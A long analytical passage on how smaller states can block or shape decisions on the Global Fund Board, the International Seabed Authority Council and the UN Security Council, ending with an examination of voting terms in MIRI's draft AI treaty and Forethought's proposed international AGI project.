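The next funding round brought in $12.64 billion by February 2026, against a target of $18 billion. The Board then approved $10.78 billion for countries for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*. That is about 18 per cent less than the previous cycle's original allocation and 8 per cent less than its reduced one. By July pledges had risen only to $12.68 billion, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

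Four implementers could have vetoed this allocation. But, as with the GEF's latest package, a rejection might have delayed the money and would not have raised the pledges. The package also affected implementers differently, because it directs money towards the poorest countries with the most disease. In 35 countries, 61 programmes, each against one of the three diseases, will receive their last grants in this cycle, and another 21 programmes in 12 countries will receive theirs in the next. Governments facing the end of their grants had a reason to object, but those that expected to keep a larger share of a smaller fund had a reason not to join them.

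The Board could do more about the consequences. In July 2026 it agreed to let countries use their own money to buy medicines and tests through the Fund's bulk-purchasing system, with bridge finance for those that cannot pay in advance (Global Fund, 2026). This helps governments that are losing grants, and because the scheme has to pay for itself, it does not depend on donors giving more.

At the same meeting, some implementing countries asked for a review of the Board's composition to better reflect the places most affected by the three diseases. Because the two groups' votes are counted separately, extra seats would not strengthen the implementers as a group, but they could shift power within it. If the implementers had 13 seats instead of ten, a motion would need nine of their votes, and five could block it. If all three new seats went to sub-Saharan Africa, its five members could block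 any motion by themselves, whereas its two members today need two allies.

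## The International Seabed Authority Council and approval by default

On the Global Fund Board, four members of either group can stop a grant. The Council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining of the deep ocean floor, has 36 members. If two members of the same small voting group vote for a mining application, the other 34 cannot reject it.

This rule came out of a compromise between the few countries that hoped to mine the seabed and the many that could not. The most sought-after deposits are polymetallic nodules, lumps of ore on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Companies are mostly interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that lies outside any country's waters.

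### The 1994 compromise

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim any part of it, and states must share the financial benefits of mining equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. Only a few industrial countries had any prospect of mining there. The other countries wanted control over those few, so the Convention put mining under the Seabed Authority, which every party automatically joins.

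Most industrial countries objected to the terms and stayed out. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention, all but one of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). An authority with hardly any mining states as members would have had little to control. Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

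Developing countries lost several concessions they had won in 1982. States no longer had to pay for a first mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. The new text also dropped the limits on seabed production and mining companies' duty to share their technology. Developing countries must now seek that technology on the open market, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". In return, most industrial countries joined. The Authority now has 172 member states, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), but the United States has never ratified the Convention.

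### Seats by interest, votes by chamber

The Agreement divides the Council's 36 seats among five groups. For voting, it sorts most members into four *chambers*, and the Council counts each chamber's votes separately.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | States with over 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals | Consumers |
| B | 4 | Four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | Investors |
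| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same metals from their own territory, at least two of them developing states | Exporters |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as island, landlocked or least developed states | Developing states |
| E | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions | Developing members join group D's chamber; the others have none |

Two of the consumers' seats are meant for particular states. One is for the largest economy in Eastern Europe, which is Russia. The other is for the state that had the world's largest economy when the Convention came into force in 1994, which was the United States. The United States can take that seat whenever it joins and wants it.

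The Assembly formally elects the Council but has little to decide, because groups A to D each nominate only as many candidates as they have seats. When more states qualify than a group has seats, the group arranges a rotation.

The Council tries to decide every matter by consensus. If it can't, an ordinary substantive decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority of any chamber can block it. When all 36 members vote, a proposal needs 24 votes, so 13 members can block it. The investor, consumer and exporter chambers have four members each, so three members of any one of them can also block a proposal, even if the other 33 members are in favour.

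Developing states also benefit from their chamber, though less. If they held 14 of the 18 regional seats, their chamber would have 20 members, and 11 of them could block a decision. Any 13 members can block one without a chamber, so the chamber would lower the number needed by only two.

### Approved unless rejected

Applications to explore or mine follow a different rule. The applicant submits a "plan of work". The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 specialists elected by the Council, reviews the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it.

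| | Commission recommends approval | Commission recommends refusal, or makes no recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What approval requires | No votes | 24 of 36 votes, with no chamber majority opposed |
| What refusal requires | 24 of 36 votes, including 3 of 4 consumers, 3 of 4 investors, 3 of 4 exporters and most of the developing chamber | No votes |
| Smallest group that can decide the outcome | 2 members of a four-state chamber can save the plan | 3 members of a four-state chamber can stop it |
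| If the Council does not decide | Approved, normally after 60 days | Not approved |

Developing states cannot reject a recommended application on their own, even if they all vote together. Eastern Europe and the Western group must each have at least one of the 18 regional seats. If developing states could hold all 18, along with the six special-interest seats, they would have 24 votes, exactly two-thirds of the Council. But when everyone votes, rejection also requires three of the four members in each of the consumer, investor and exporter chambers, or at least nine members in total. The Agreement guarantees developing states two of the four exporter seats, one short of a majority in that chamber.

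The investors would probably be the hardest to persuade. They come from the states that have spent most on seabed mining, and many of those states have their own contracts to protect. According to the International Seabed Authority's list of documents for 2026, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian and South Korean contractors applied that year to extend exploration contracts. A government whose own contractor may soon apply to mine has good reason not to reject someone else's application. China, which also has large mining interests, could be an awkward ally for other developing countries on this question.

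Delay does not help opponents either, because a recommended application passes after 60 days without a decision unless the Council has agreed on a longer period. The gap between the Council's two meetings in 2026 was nearly four months, from 19 March to 13 July, so without an extension, an application put off from one meeting to the next would pass in between. The Agreement does not specify what majority an extension needs, but if it counts as a question of procedure, 19 of 36 votes would be enough. The 60-day limit resembles the Global Fund's no-objection procedure, but stopping an application in the Council takes far more objectors.

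Opponents have a much better chance in the Commission. If all 41 members attend, 21 must vote for an application for the Commission to recommend it. Without that recommendation, the applicant, rather than its opponents, needs two-thirds of the Council. The 60 days begin only once the Commission has made a recommendation. But Commission members are meant to judge whether an application meets the legal and technical requirements, which leaves a government that opposes mining on principle with few arguments. If the Council did reject a plan, the applicant could take the dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

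The rule also assumes that the Commission has proper requirements to apply, but the Authority has not finished writing them for commercial mining.

### One objection can hold up the mining code

Article 161 of the Convention requires consensus in the Council for a few decisions and defines it as the absence of any formal objection. The Council needs consensus to adopt rules on prospecting, exploration and mining, to recommend rules on sharing the proceeds to the Assembly, to take measures to protect developing countries that mine the same metals on land, and to adopt amendments to the part of the Convention that deals with the seabed. The 1994 Agreement left this requirement in place.

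Every member of the Council has a veto on these subjects, so a small island state in a special-interest seat can block the mining rules just as China can. No excluded state has comparable power at the IAEA, the GEF or the Global Fund.

Between 2000 and 2012, the Authority adopted rules for exploring three types of mineral deposit, and it has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Rules for commercial mining, usually called the mining code, are still under negotiation. In March 2026 the Council failed to settle how to share benefits, who is liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). In July it worked through a third version of the consolidated text, made progress on test mining and on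 rules against monopolies, and then adopted a decision on how to continue.

Meanwhile, a growing number of countries want to keep mining from starting. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more about deep-sea ecosystems. They include Mexico, Brazil and Britain, so the group is not limited to states without the technology. Some developing countries favor mining. Nauru and Tonga sponsor mining contractors and hope to earn money from them.

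Greenpeace and the Center for Biological Diversity argue that countries should not hurry to finish the code. Quoted in finanzen.at's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), they call its adoption an irreversible trigger that would open the way for mining applications. The voting rules support their argument, because one member can block the code before it is adopted, but afterwards opponents of a recommended application will need 24 votes and a majority in all four chambers to block it. A government that cares about environmental limits therefore has to get them into the code, because it will have little chance to add them when an application arrives.

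In the July debate over technical standards, the African Group wanted standards for inspections, reporting and remote monitoring in place before anyone applied to mine. Germany also wanted more standards in the first phase of the work. China replied that the first phase should not expand indefinitely and should include only what applicants need to prepare their applications. The African and German requests are reasonable, but each delays the date when mining could begin.

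It is hard to know how much of the delay the veto has caused. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, and the rules have to cover royalties, inspections, accidents and disputes, which would take years to negotiate under any voting rule. Members have also not needed to object formally, since they can keep proposing changes to an unfinished text. The Commission's chair reported in July that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the delay in finishing the rules.

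Opponents have another, weaker opportunity to block the code in the Assembly, which must approve it after the Council adopts it. Approval needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 172 member states voted, 58 could block approval, 12 more than the 46 countries that want a moratorium or pause. Only 85 members attended the Assembly in July 2026, and if the same number voted, 29 would be enough. But a code adopted by the Council applies provisionally pending the Assembly's approval, so a blocked vote would not by itself prevent mining.

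The 1994 Agreement has a two-year rule meant to prevent endless delay. If a state whose national intends to apply for a mining contract asks for the code, the Council must complete it within two years. If it misses that deadline while an application is pending, the Council must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the Convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

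Nauru made such a request in 2021, on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, and the two years ended in July 2023 without an adopted code. States disagree about whether the word "consider" allows the Council to refuse. The company never tested this, because it sought approval from the United States instead of applying to the Authority.

Delay also costs some excluded states money, because without mining there are no proceeds to share. The Council also does not have to consider making the Enterprise independent until it approves someone's mining plan or receives a proposal for a joint venture with the Enterprise. A developing country that wants mining revenue may therefore see the moratorium as another way of keeping it out, even though many of the moratorium's supporters are developing countries.

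### The American route

The Metals Company announced during the Council's meeting in March 2025 that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such applications. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) describes the order's aim as American leadership in seabed minerals "both within and beyond national jurisdiction".

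An American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress meant it as an interim arrangement while governments were still negotiating the Convention (The Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). The United States treats such mining as a freedom of the high seas that does not require the Authority's permission. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that "any unilateral action" on deep-sea mining would violate international law.

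American officials have moved much faster than the Council. On 21 January 2026 NOAA published a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company's subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. By May NOAA had found the application fully compliant with the Act, and on 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Three other companies have applied for exploration licences in the same zone.

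Part of the area is covered by exploration contracts that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold from the Authority. The company is therefore asking the United States for permission to mine some seabed that its subsidiaries already have an exclusive right to explore under the treaty.

Excluded states have no vote in NOAA's decision. Under the executive order, officials are to study whether international benefit-sharing would be feasible (Akin's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025)), but the United States would decide whether to share anything and with whom. The main formal way to slow the permits is through American courts. In September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of another application from the same subsidiary, arguing that the agency had withheld material the public was entitled to review (Center for Biological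 Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

### What the Council can still reach

A state that never joined a treaty has no duty to obey the treaty's board. In 1982 the United States had to suspend its participation in the IAEA to put pressure on the other members. It had no membership to suspend at the Seabed Authority, because it never joined the treaty. The 1994 negotiators had reserved the United States a seat in a chamber where three votes can block an ordinary decision, and had dropped the terms on technology and production. The United States still stayed out, and the developing countries did not get back what they had conceded.

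The Council's veto over the code may have made the American route more attractive. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes the company's move as a way around stalled negotiations at the Authority. Commercial motives and a sympathetic administration surely mattered too, so the company might have left the Authority's process even if the code had been finished sooner. But delay at the Authority restrains a company only while it cannot get a permit elsewhere.

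The Council does have authority over the company's subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, because they hold contracts with the Authority. Largely because of the American applications, the Council asked the Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations. The two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give the companies enough information to answer the inquiry. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents the orders as a victory. However, the orders are provisional and protect the companies' right to a fair procedure. They do not settle whether the companies broke their contracts.

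NORI's exploration contract was due to expire at about the same time. The 1994 Agreement says that the Council "shall" extend a contract by up to five years if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission recommended the extension. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many members argued the inquiry was a separate matter, and the Council agreed to extend the contract. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), some Council members criticised the decision. The company kept its rights under the treaty while it waited for a permit from a government that has not joined the treaty.

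At the Assembly a week later, members considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on mining by states outside the Convention. The Authority's website lists no decision to request one. An opinion would not bind the United States, but it could help governments and courts in member countries act against companies within their jurisdiction. Canada, where The Metals Company is based, is a party to the Convention, as are Nauru and Tonga.

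Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition have urged the Authority to suspend or terminate contracts if necessary. Suspending or terminating a contract would presumably be an ordinary decision of substance, which three investor states could block. If the decision passed, NORI would lose its exclusive rights under the treaty, but its American sister company could still mine the same seabed with a permit from NOAA.

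## The elected members of the UN Security Council

Any one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block an ordinary decision, whereas at the Seabed Authority it takes three members of a four-member chamber. The Council's ten elected members have no veto and serve two-year terms. But they vote on weightier matters than most seat-holders elsewhere, because the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member.

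### Who gets elected, and how often

Of the ten elected seats, Africa has three and Eastern Europe has one. Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe with a few allied states have two each. Five seats come up for election every year. A candidate needs votes from two-thirds of the states voting in the General Assembly, and a departing member cannot stand again immediately. People's Daily Online's *5 countries elected non-permanent members to UN Security Council* (2026) lists the winners for 2027–28: Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe. Kyrgyzstan has never served before. When it won the seat, it apparently still could not stand for the IAEA Board because it belonged to none of the IAEA's area groups.

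If the 188 states without permanent seats took strict turns, each would serve about once every 38 years. In practice, larger states serve far more often. Brazil and Japan each served 16 years on the Council between 1946 and 2001, while Paraguay served two (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*).

Regional groups usually agree on their candidates in advance. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, reports that roughly 24 per cent of elections are contested. He also finds that states that gave more foreign aid were more likely to win a seat between 1960 and 2022. In its 1998 campaign, the Netherlands handed out laminated cards showing how much aid it gave. His data cover mainly rich donors, so the finding about aid may not hold for a contest between two poor states.

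### Nine votes and five vetoes

| Type of decision | Needed to pass | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | One permanent member voting no, or any seven members withholding support |
| Procedural | 9 of 15 votes | Any seven members withholding support |

If seven elected members withhold support, at most eight votes remain and the draft fails, even if all five permanent members want it. An elected member's abstention has the same effect as a no vote, unlike on the IAEA Board. A permanent member's abstention is not a veto, so the ten elected members could pass a resolution by themselves if all five permanent members abstained. If one permanent member votes no, the draft fails even if the other 14 members support it.

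Kuziemko and Werker cite Barry O'Neill's attempt to measure this imbalance with the Shapley-Shubik index. The index supposes that members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. A member's score is the share of orders in which its arrival makes the coalition a winning one. An elected member's arrival does this only if it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three elected ones, which happens in about 0.19 per cent of orders. Each permanent member scores 19.6 per cent, so the ten elected members together have less than 2 per cent of the voting power. The calculation ignores abstention, so it understates what elected members can do when a permanent member dislikes a text but will not veto it.

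The elected members' collective block seldom shows up in the record. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, assembled 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. Permanent members vetoed 230 of these drafts, and only 41 failed for lack of votes. The figure of 41 must understate the block's effect, because sponsors usually know the count beforehand and avoid votes they would lose. For example, the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. The United States invaded without that authorisation.

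A permanent member can also benefit when a draft resolution falls short of the nine votes it needs. In 2014 a draft backed by the Arab Group, which called for Israeli forces to leave occupied territory by the end of 2017, won eight votes. Five elected members and Britain withheld support. The United States voted no, but SCProcedure, a website on the Council's procedure, explains that this was not a veto because the draft lacked the required votes. With one more vote in favour, the United States would have had to use its veto to block the draft.

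### Procedural votes

No permanent member can veto a procedural decision, such as whether to discuss a subject or let an outsider speak. Nine of the ten elected members could pass such a decision even if all five permanent members voted against it. In January 1992 the Council voted ten to one to accept Palestine's request to take part in a debate. The United States voted no, and Belgium, Britain, France and Hungary abstained, according to Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*.

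China used such a vote in December 2017 to try to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2018) recounts that supporters of the discussion won for the fourth year running. Although China could have vetoed any resolution on the subject, it could not keep the subject off the agenda.

Members have called these procedural votes more often over time. SCProcedure counts five in the 2000s, 13 in the 2010s and at least 15 since 2020. These votes give elected members something like the IAEA's call-in, though a contested item in the Council needs nine supporters instead of one. They take place only in formal meetings, and members do much of their bargaining in closed consultations, where the rules on procedural votes do not apply.

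### Resolution 2728 and the vetoed Gaza drafts

The elected members can also write a resolution together. On 25 March 2024, after 171 days of war in Gaza, Mozambique introduced a text on behalf of all ten. It demanded the release of all hostages and an immediate ceasefire for Ramadan, leading to a lasting one. The Council adopted it as resolution 2728, with 14 votes in favor and the United States abstaining (UN, 2024). It was the Council's first ceasefire resolution of the war, after several failed attempts (Nicholson, 2024).

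The resolution did not bring a lasting ceasefire. In November 2024 the ten elected members put forward another draft, which demanded an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. It also won 14 votes, but this time the United States vetoed it (UN Geneva, *United States vetoes Gaza ceasefire resolution at Security Council*, 2024).

By June 2025 five of the ten elected seats had changed hands, and the new group tried again with a draft resolution. It demanded a permanent ceasefire, the release of all hostages and an end to all restrictions on aid entering Gaza (Security Council Report, *S/2025/353*, 2025). On 4 June fourteen members, including Britain and France, voted for the draft, and the United States vetoed it. The US representative called the text "unacceptable for what it does say" and for what it left out. The United States vetoed a similar joint draft on 18 September (UN, 2025).

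The vote count was the same each time, and only the American position changed. The Biden administration abstained in March 2024 and vetoed in November, so a change of president does not explain the difference. The March text asked for a ceasefire limited at first to one month, which may have made it easier for Washington to tolerate. The vetoed drafts created no obligations, but to block them the United States had to oppose its closest allies in public and explain why, which it was willing to do three times.

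In September 2026, eight days after the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council, the United States proposed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China vetoed the draft. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions, one of them Pakistan's. Only three of the votes in favour could have come from permanent members, so at least eight elected members must have supported the draft. Russia and China argue that the sanctions themselves expired in October 2025, which Britain denies.

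Here the default was expiry, which helped the states that wanted less oversight. A panel whose mandate expires needs a new decision to continue, so one veto can end it. Russia had used its veto this way in March 2024 to end 14 years of expert monitoring of North Korean sanctions.

### Drafting and short terms

Elected members usually have to react to someone else's text. On most subjects, one or two members, called *penholders*, draft texts and lead the negotiations. Britain, France and the United States, all permanent members, do most of this work. The elected ten object to this concentration, according to Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026). There are exceptions, such as China, which led on general Afghan issues in early 2026, according to SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026).

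The penholders appointed themselves, and other members don't have to defer to them. A 2024 Council note says that any member "should have the opportunity" to draft, and the rules allow rival texts on the same subject. A small mission that used this right would still need staff and time to write a draft and find nine votes for it.

An elected member would also need to see the other side's text early enough to study it. Russia's UN mission complains that penholders set artificial deadlines that leave experts no time for a full review. Russia has an interest in weakening the three Western penholders, but short deadlines would hurt an elected member with few legal and regional experts more than they hurt Russia.

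Elected members serve for two years, which is little time to learn the work. The five states elected in June 2026 had about seven months to prepare, and many states return so rarely that few of their diplomats will have worked on the Council before. Permanent members keep staff and files from earlier negotiations. Denmark and Pakistan wrote the paper for an August 2026 debate on the Council's working methods, and Pakistan had spoken for all ten elected members in the previous debate. Both leave the Council at the end of 2026, so other states will have to take up the issue.

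Disputes over committee posts further shorten the useful part of a term. Elected members usually chair the committees that oversee sanctions. In mid-September 2026 the Council still had not agreed on that year's chairs, and the Iran committee could not work without a chair. For a member whose term ended that December, the delay had used up more than a third of its two years. The UK government's *We all have a stake in upholding the Security Council's mandate* (2025) acknowledged that late agreement had already affected the committees' work in 2025.

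### Aid to elected members

Kuziemko and Werker tested whether countries receive more foreign aid while they hold an elected seat. They used American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. Countries that win seats may be ones that donors favour anyway, so the two economists compared each country with itself in other years:

ln(aid) = β × (on the Council) + country effect + year effect + regional trend + error

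For American aid they estimated β at 0.466, so a seat was associated with about 59 per cent more aid (e^0.466 ≈ 1.59). To measure how much a vote was worth, they then sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council.

| Years on the Council | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +59% (weak evidence) | +8% (could be chance) |
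| Least news coverage | No clear change | No clear change |
| Middle group | +54% (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Most news coverage | +169% | +53% |

The estimate for all years is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. The results for the busiest years are stronger. They are also harder to attribute to other causes, because a country campaigns for its seat years ahead and cannot know whether a crisis will fall within its term.

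American aid rose in the year of election, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back towards its old level. This timing also suggests that a seat did more than draw attention to a country's poverty, which should have led to longer-lasting aid. On average a member could expect an additional $16 million from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. The clearest increase among the UN agencies came from UNICEF, which Americans had always led.

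None of this proves that aid changed votes. As Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge, nobody can observe how a government would have voted without the money, and sponsors tend to settle the outcome before the vote.

Dreher and colleagues also examined how members voted. Using aid data from 1960 to 2015, they found only a weak link between American aid and membership alone. Members that voted with the United States every time in a given year received about 42 per cent more American aid, and 51 per cent more in loans from both the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Members that disagreed even once saw no clear increase. Friendly countries got the extra money mainly as direct American aid, and less friendly ones through the two lenders, where American voters were less likely to notice it. Loans from the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, showed no such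 pattern.

A government that was moving closer to Washington for other reasons might both vote with it and receive more aid. Dreher and colleagues controlled for General Assembly votes to reduce this problem, but they concede they cannot rule it out.

Other researchers tested the link between membership and aid in *Foreign aid funnel?* by randomly shuffling the dates of countries' Council terms and comparing the real correlations with those produced by the shuffled dates. The test "largely validates existing findings". The evidence on China is mixed, according to *Strategies of a rising power* (2025), so the pattern may not extend to every permanent member.

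Together, the studies make it likely that the United States rewards elected members for their votes, and fairly likely that some votes change as a result. The sums are small for a great power, which needs to win over only one member to break a blocking group of exactly seven. The United States can also punish members, as it did when it cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

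The reward seems to depend on how a member votes, which is easy to check because Council votes are public. Secret ballots would make such deals harder to enforce but would also hide a member's vote from its citizens and from the region that nominated it.

Citizens of elected members may gain little from the extra aid their governments receive. Misum's *Trading favors* (2022) reports that during Council terms, areas that share the national leader's ethnicity receive more World Bank projects and larger commitments than in other years. In a study described by Good Authority, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith found that members' economies grew more slowly during their terms and their governments became less democratic. They blame the aid that governments receive in exchange for political favours.

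## What proposed AI bodies offer states outside the frontier

States outside the AI frontier would often get less power than an elected member of the UN Security Council has, which can vote but can be overruled by a veto. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that gives them no vote. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a joint AI project that would sell them votes. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" have mostly not said who would sit on its board. Existing UN forums advise and discuss but make no binding decisions.

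### A council of two

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bars every party from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that make up training). Some models had already passed that limit by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many. The United States and China would therefore have to stop such training too. Their privilege is that, at the start, they alone have seats on the Executive Council, which governs the agreement.

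The Council sets policy and the budget, approves inspections and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Under Article III, the Council's "proactive" decisions "require consensus among members", so either country can block them. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions.

Other parties can take part in the Council's debates only if it invites them. The Council may hold sessions with "selected additional Parties" and may show them sensitive information. This comment-only seat is less secure than those on the Global Fund Board because the Council can invite different parties each time or none at all.

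Article III has no procedure for admitting new Council members. According to the notes, the drafters avoid a "preemptive stand" on who should join and leave it to negotiation, where each state would use whatever advantages it has. They expect to include states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential chipmaking equipment, could demand a seat in return for signing, much as West Germany and Japan won concessions before they joined the NPT. Most African and Latin American states have nothing comparable to withhold.

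A state that signed first and asked for a seat later would be in a weaker position. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, which takes effect "upon consensus of the Executive Council", so both Washington and Beijing would have to agree. They would have good reason to refuse, because a third member would get the same veto they have, and the drafters want to limit how many parties must approve a change. The drafters describe the Council as modelled on the nuclear regime's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them.

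Any party outside the Council can still challenge another party, including the United States or China, over a suspected breach. The other government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines are short compared with the pace of the IAEA Board, where China has been raising AUKUS since 2021. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can request an inspection at short notice, and the inspectors for any inspection that goes ahead need its approval.

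But the Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member whose own site is under suspicion. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of data centres on their own territory. The Council can also order a violator to give up AI hardware or can call for sanctions, but a violator that sat on the Council would presumably have to consent.

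The two governments also get information and control that others do not. A training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either may refuse. A Brazilian university training a medium-sized model would need both approvals, but Brazil would have no inspector in Nevada or Guizhou. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. Other parties have no right to this information and would have to rely on what the Council shared or what their own intelligence services found.

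On paper, Article XII gives a state outside the Council its most drastic power. Any party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The party does not need the Council's permission, although the Council reviews the action afterwards. A strong military power could use this right against a weak state, but hardly anyone could use it against the United States or China.

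Parties outside the Council have even less power over the rules themselves. They may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but is "not obligated to adopt". They may also attend a review conference, held every three years, which can assess the agreement but has no stated power to change it. Two governments could therefore rewrite the treaty for all the other parties, whereas two-thirds of the IAEA's members must accept any amendment to its Statute.

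Leaving is also unattractive. A state must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still be the target of Protective Actions. These terms apply to every party, but they would be much easier to impose on Malaysia than on China.

In return, states outside the Council pay nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council members fund between them. The drafters also suggest offering these states security and access to AI infrastructure. If the Council cannot agree, the limits on training stay as they are, so neither Washington nor Beijing can loosen them without the other. States that fear a race between the two therefore benefit from both vetoes while the two governments distrust each other, but the vetoes do not protect them if the two agree to loosen the limits.

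This is fairly close to how the two governments already deal with each other. Their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" has no seats for other states. If it produced a treaty, those states would probably receive a text that was hard to change, as most governments did with the IAEA's Statute in 1956. MIRI's draft would at least give them a written agreement and the right to an answer within five days.

### Votes in proportion to equity

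Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Countries would buy equity in a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Members would stop training their own frontier models. The plan is a work in progress, and its author is now more hesitant about it, but its voting terms are precise enough to test.

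The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight share 15 per cent, an average of just under 2 per cent each. Another 10 per cent is for countries "in good standing", meaning they have stopped training frontier models and have not attacked members. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies. China may buy some of this, but Forethought does not propose it as a founder because it presumes the United States would refuse.

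Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies have no votes. Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. A member needs the project's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and neither that approval nor the threshold is on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore decide by itself what Canada or Germany may train.

Major decisions include which company develops AGI, what limits apply to the AGI's values, when to deploy it, who may join, which countries are in good standing, and amendments to the treaty. In Forethought's summary, these decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, a big difference that may be an oversight.

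It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft treaty ties votes to equity and excludes only companies, which suggests that it does. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for non-members in good standing, whose benefits are profits, access to AI models, trade and promises to respect their sovereignty. It seems more likely that the 10 per cent carries no votes.

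The table shows the shares under both readings, assuming that unsold equity does not count and that the two-thirds is a share of voting equity.

| What carries votes | United States | All nine founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve votes, and countries have bought all 23% | 52.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| Reserve does not vote, and countries have bought all 23% | 57.8% | 74.4% | 25.6% |
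| Reserve votes, and no other country has bought in | 67.5% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Reserve does not vote, and no other country has bought in | 77.6% | 100% | 0% |

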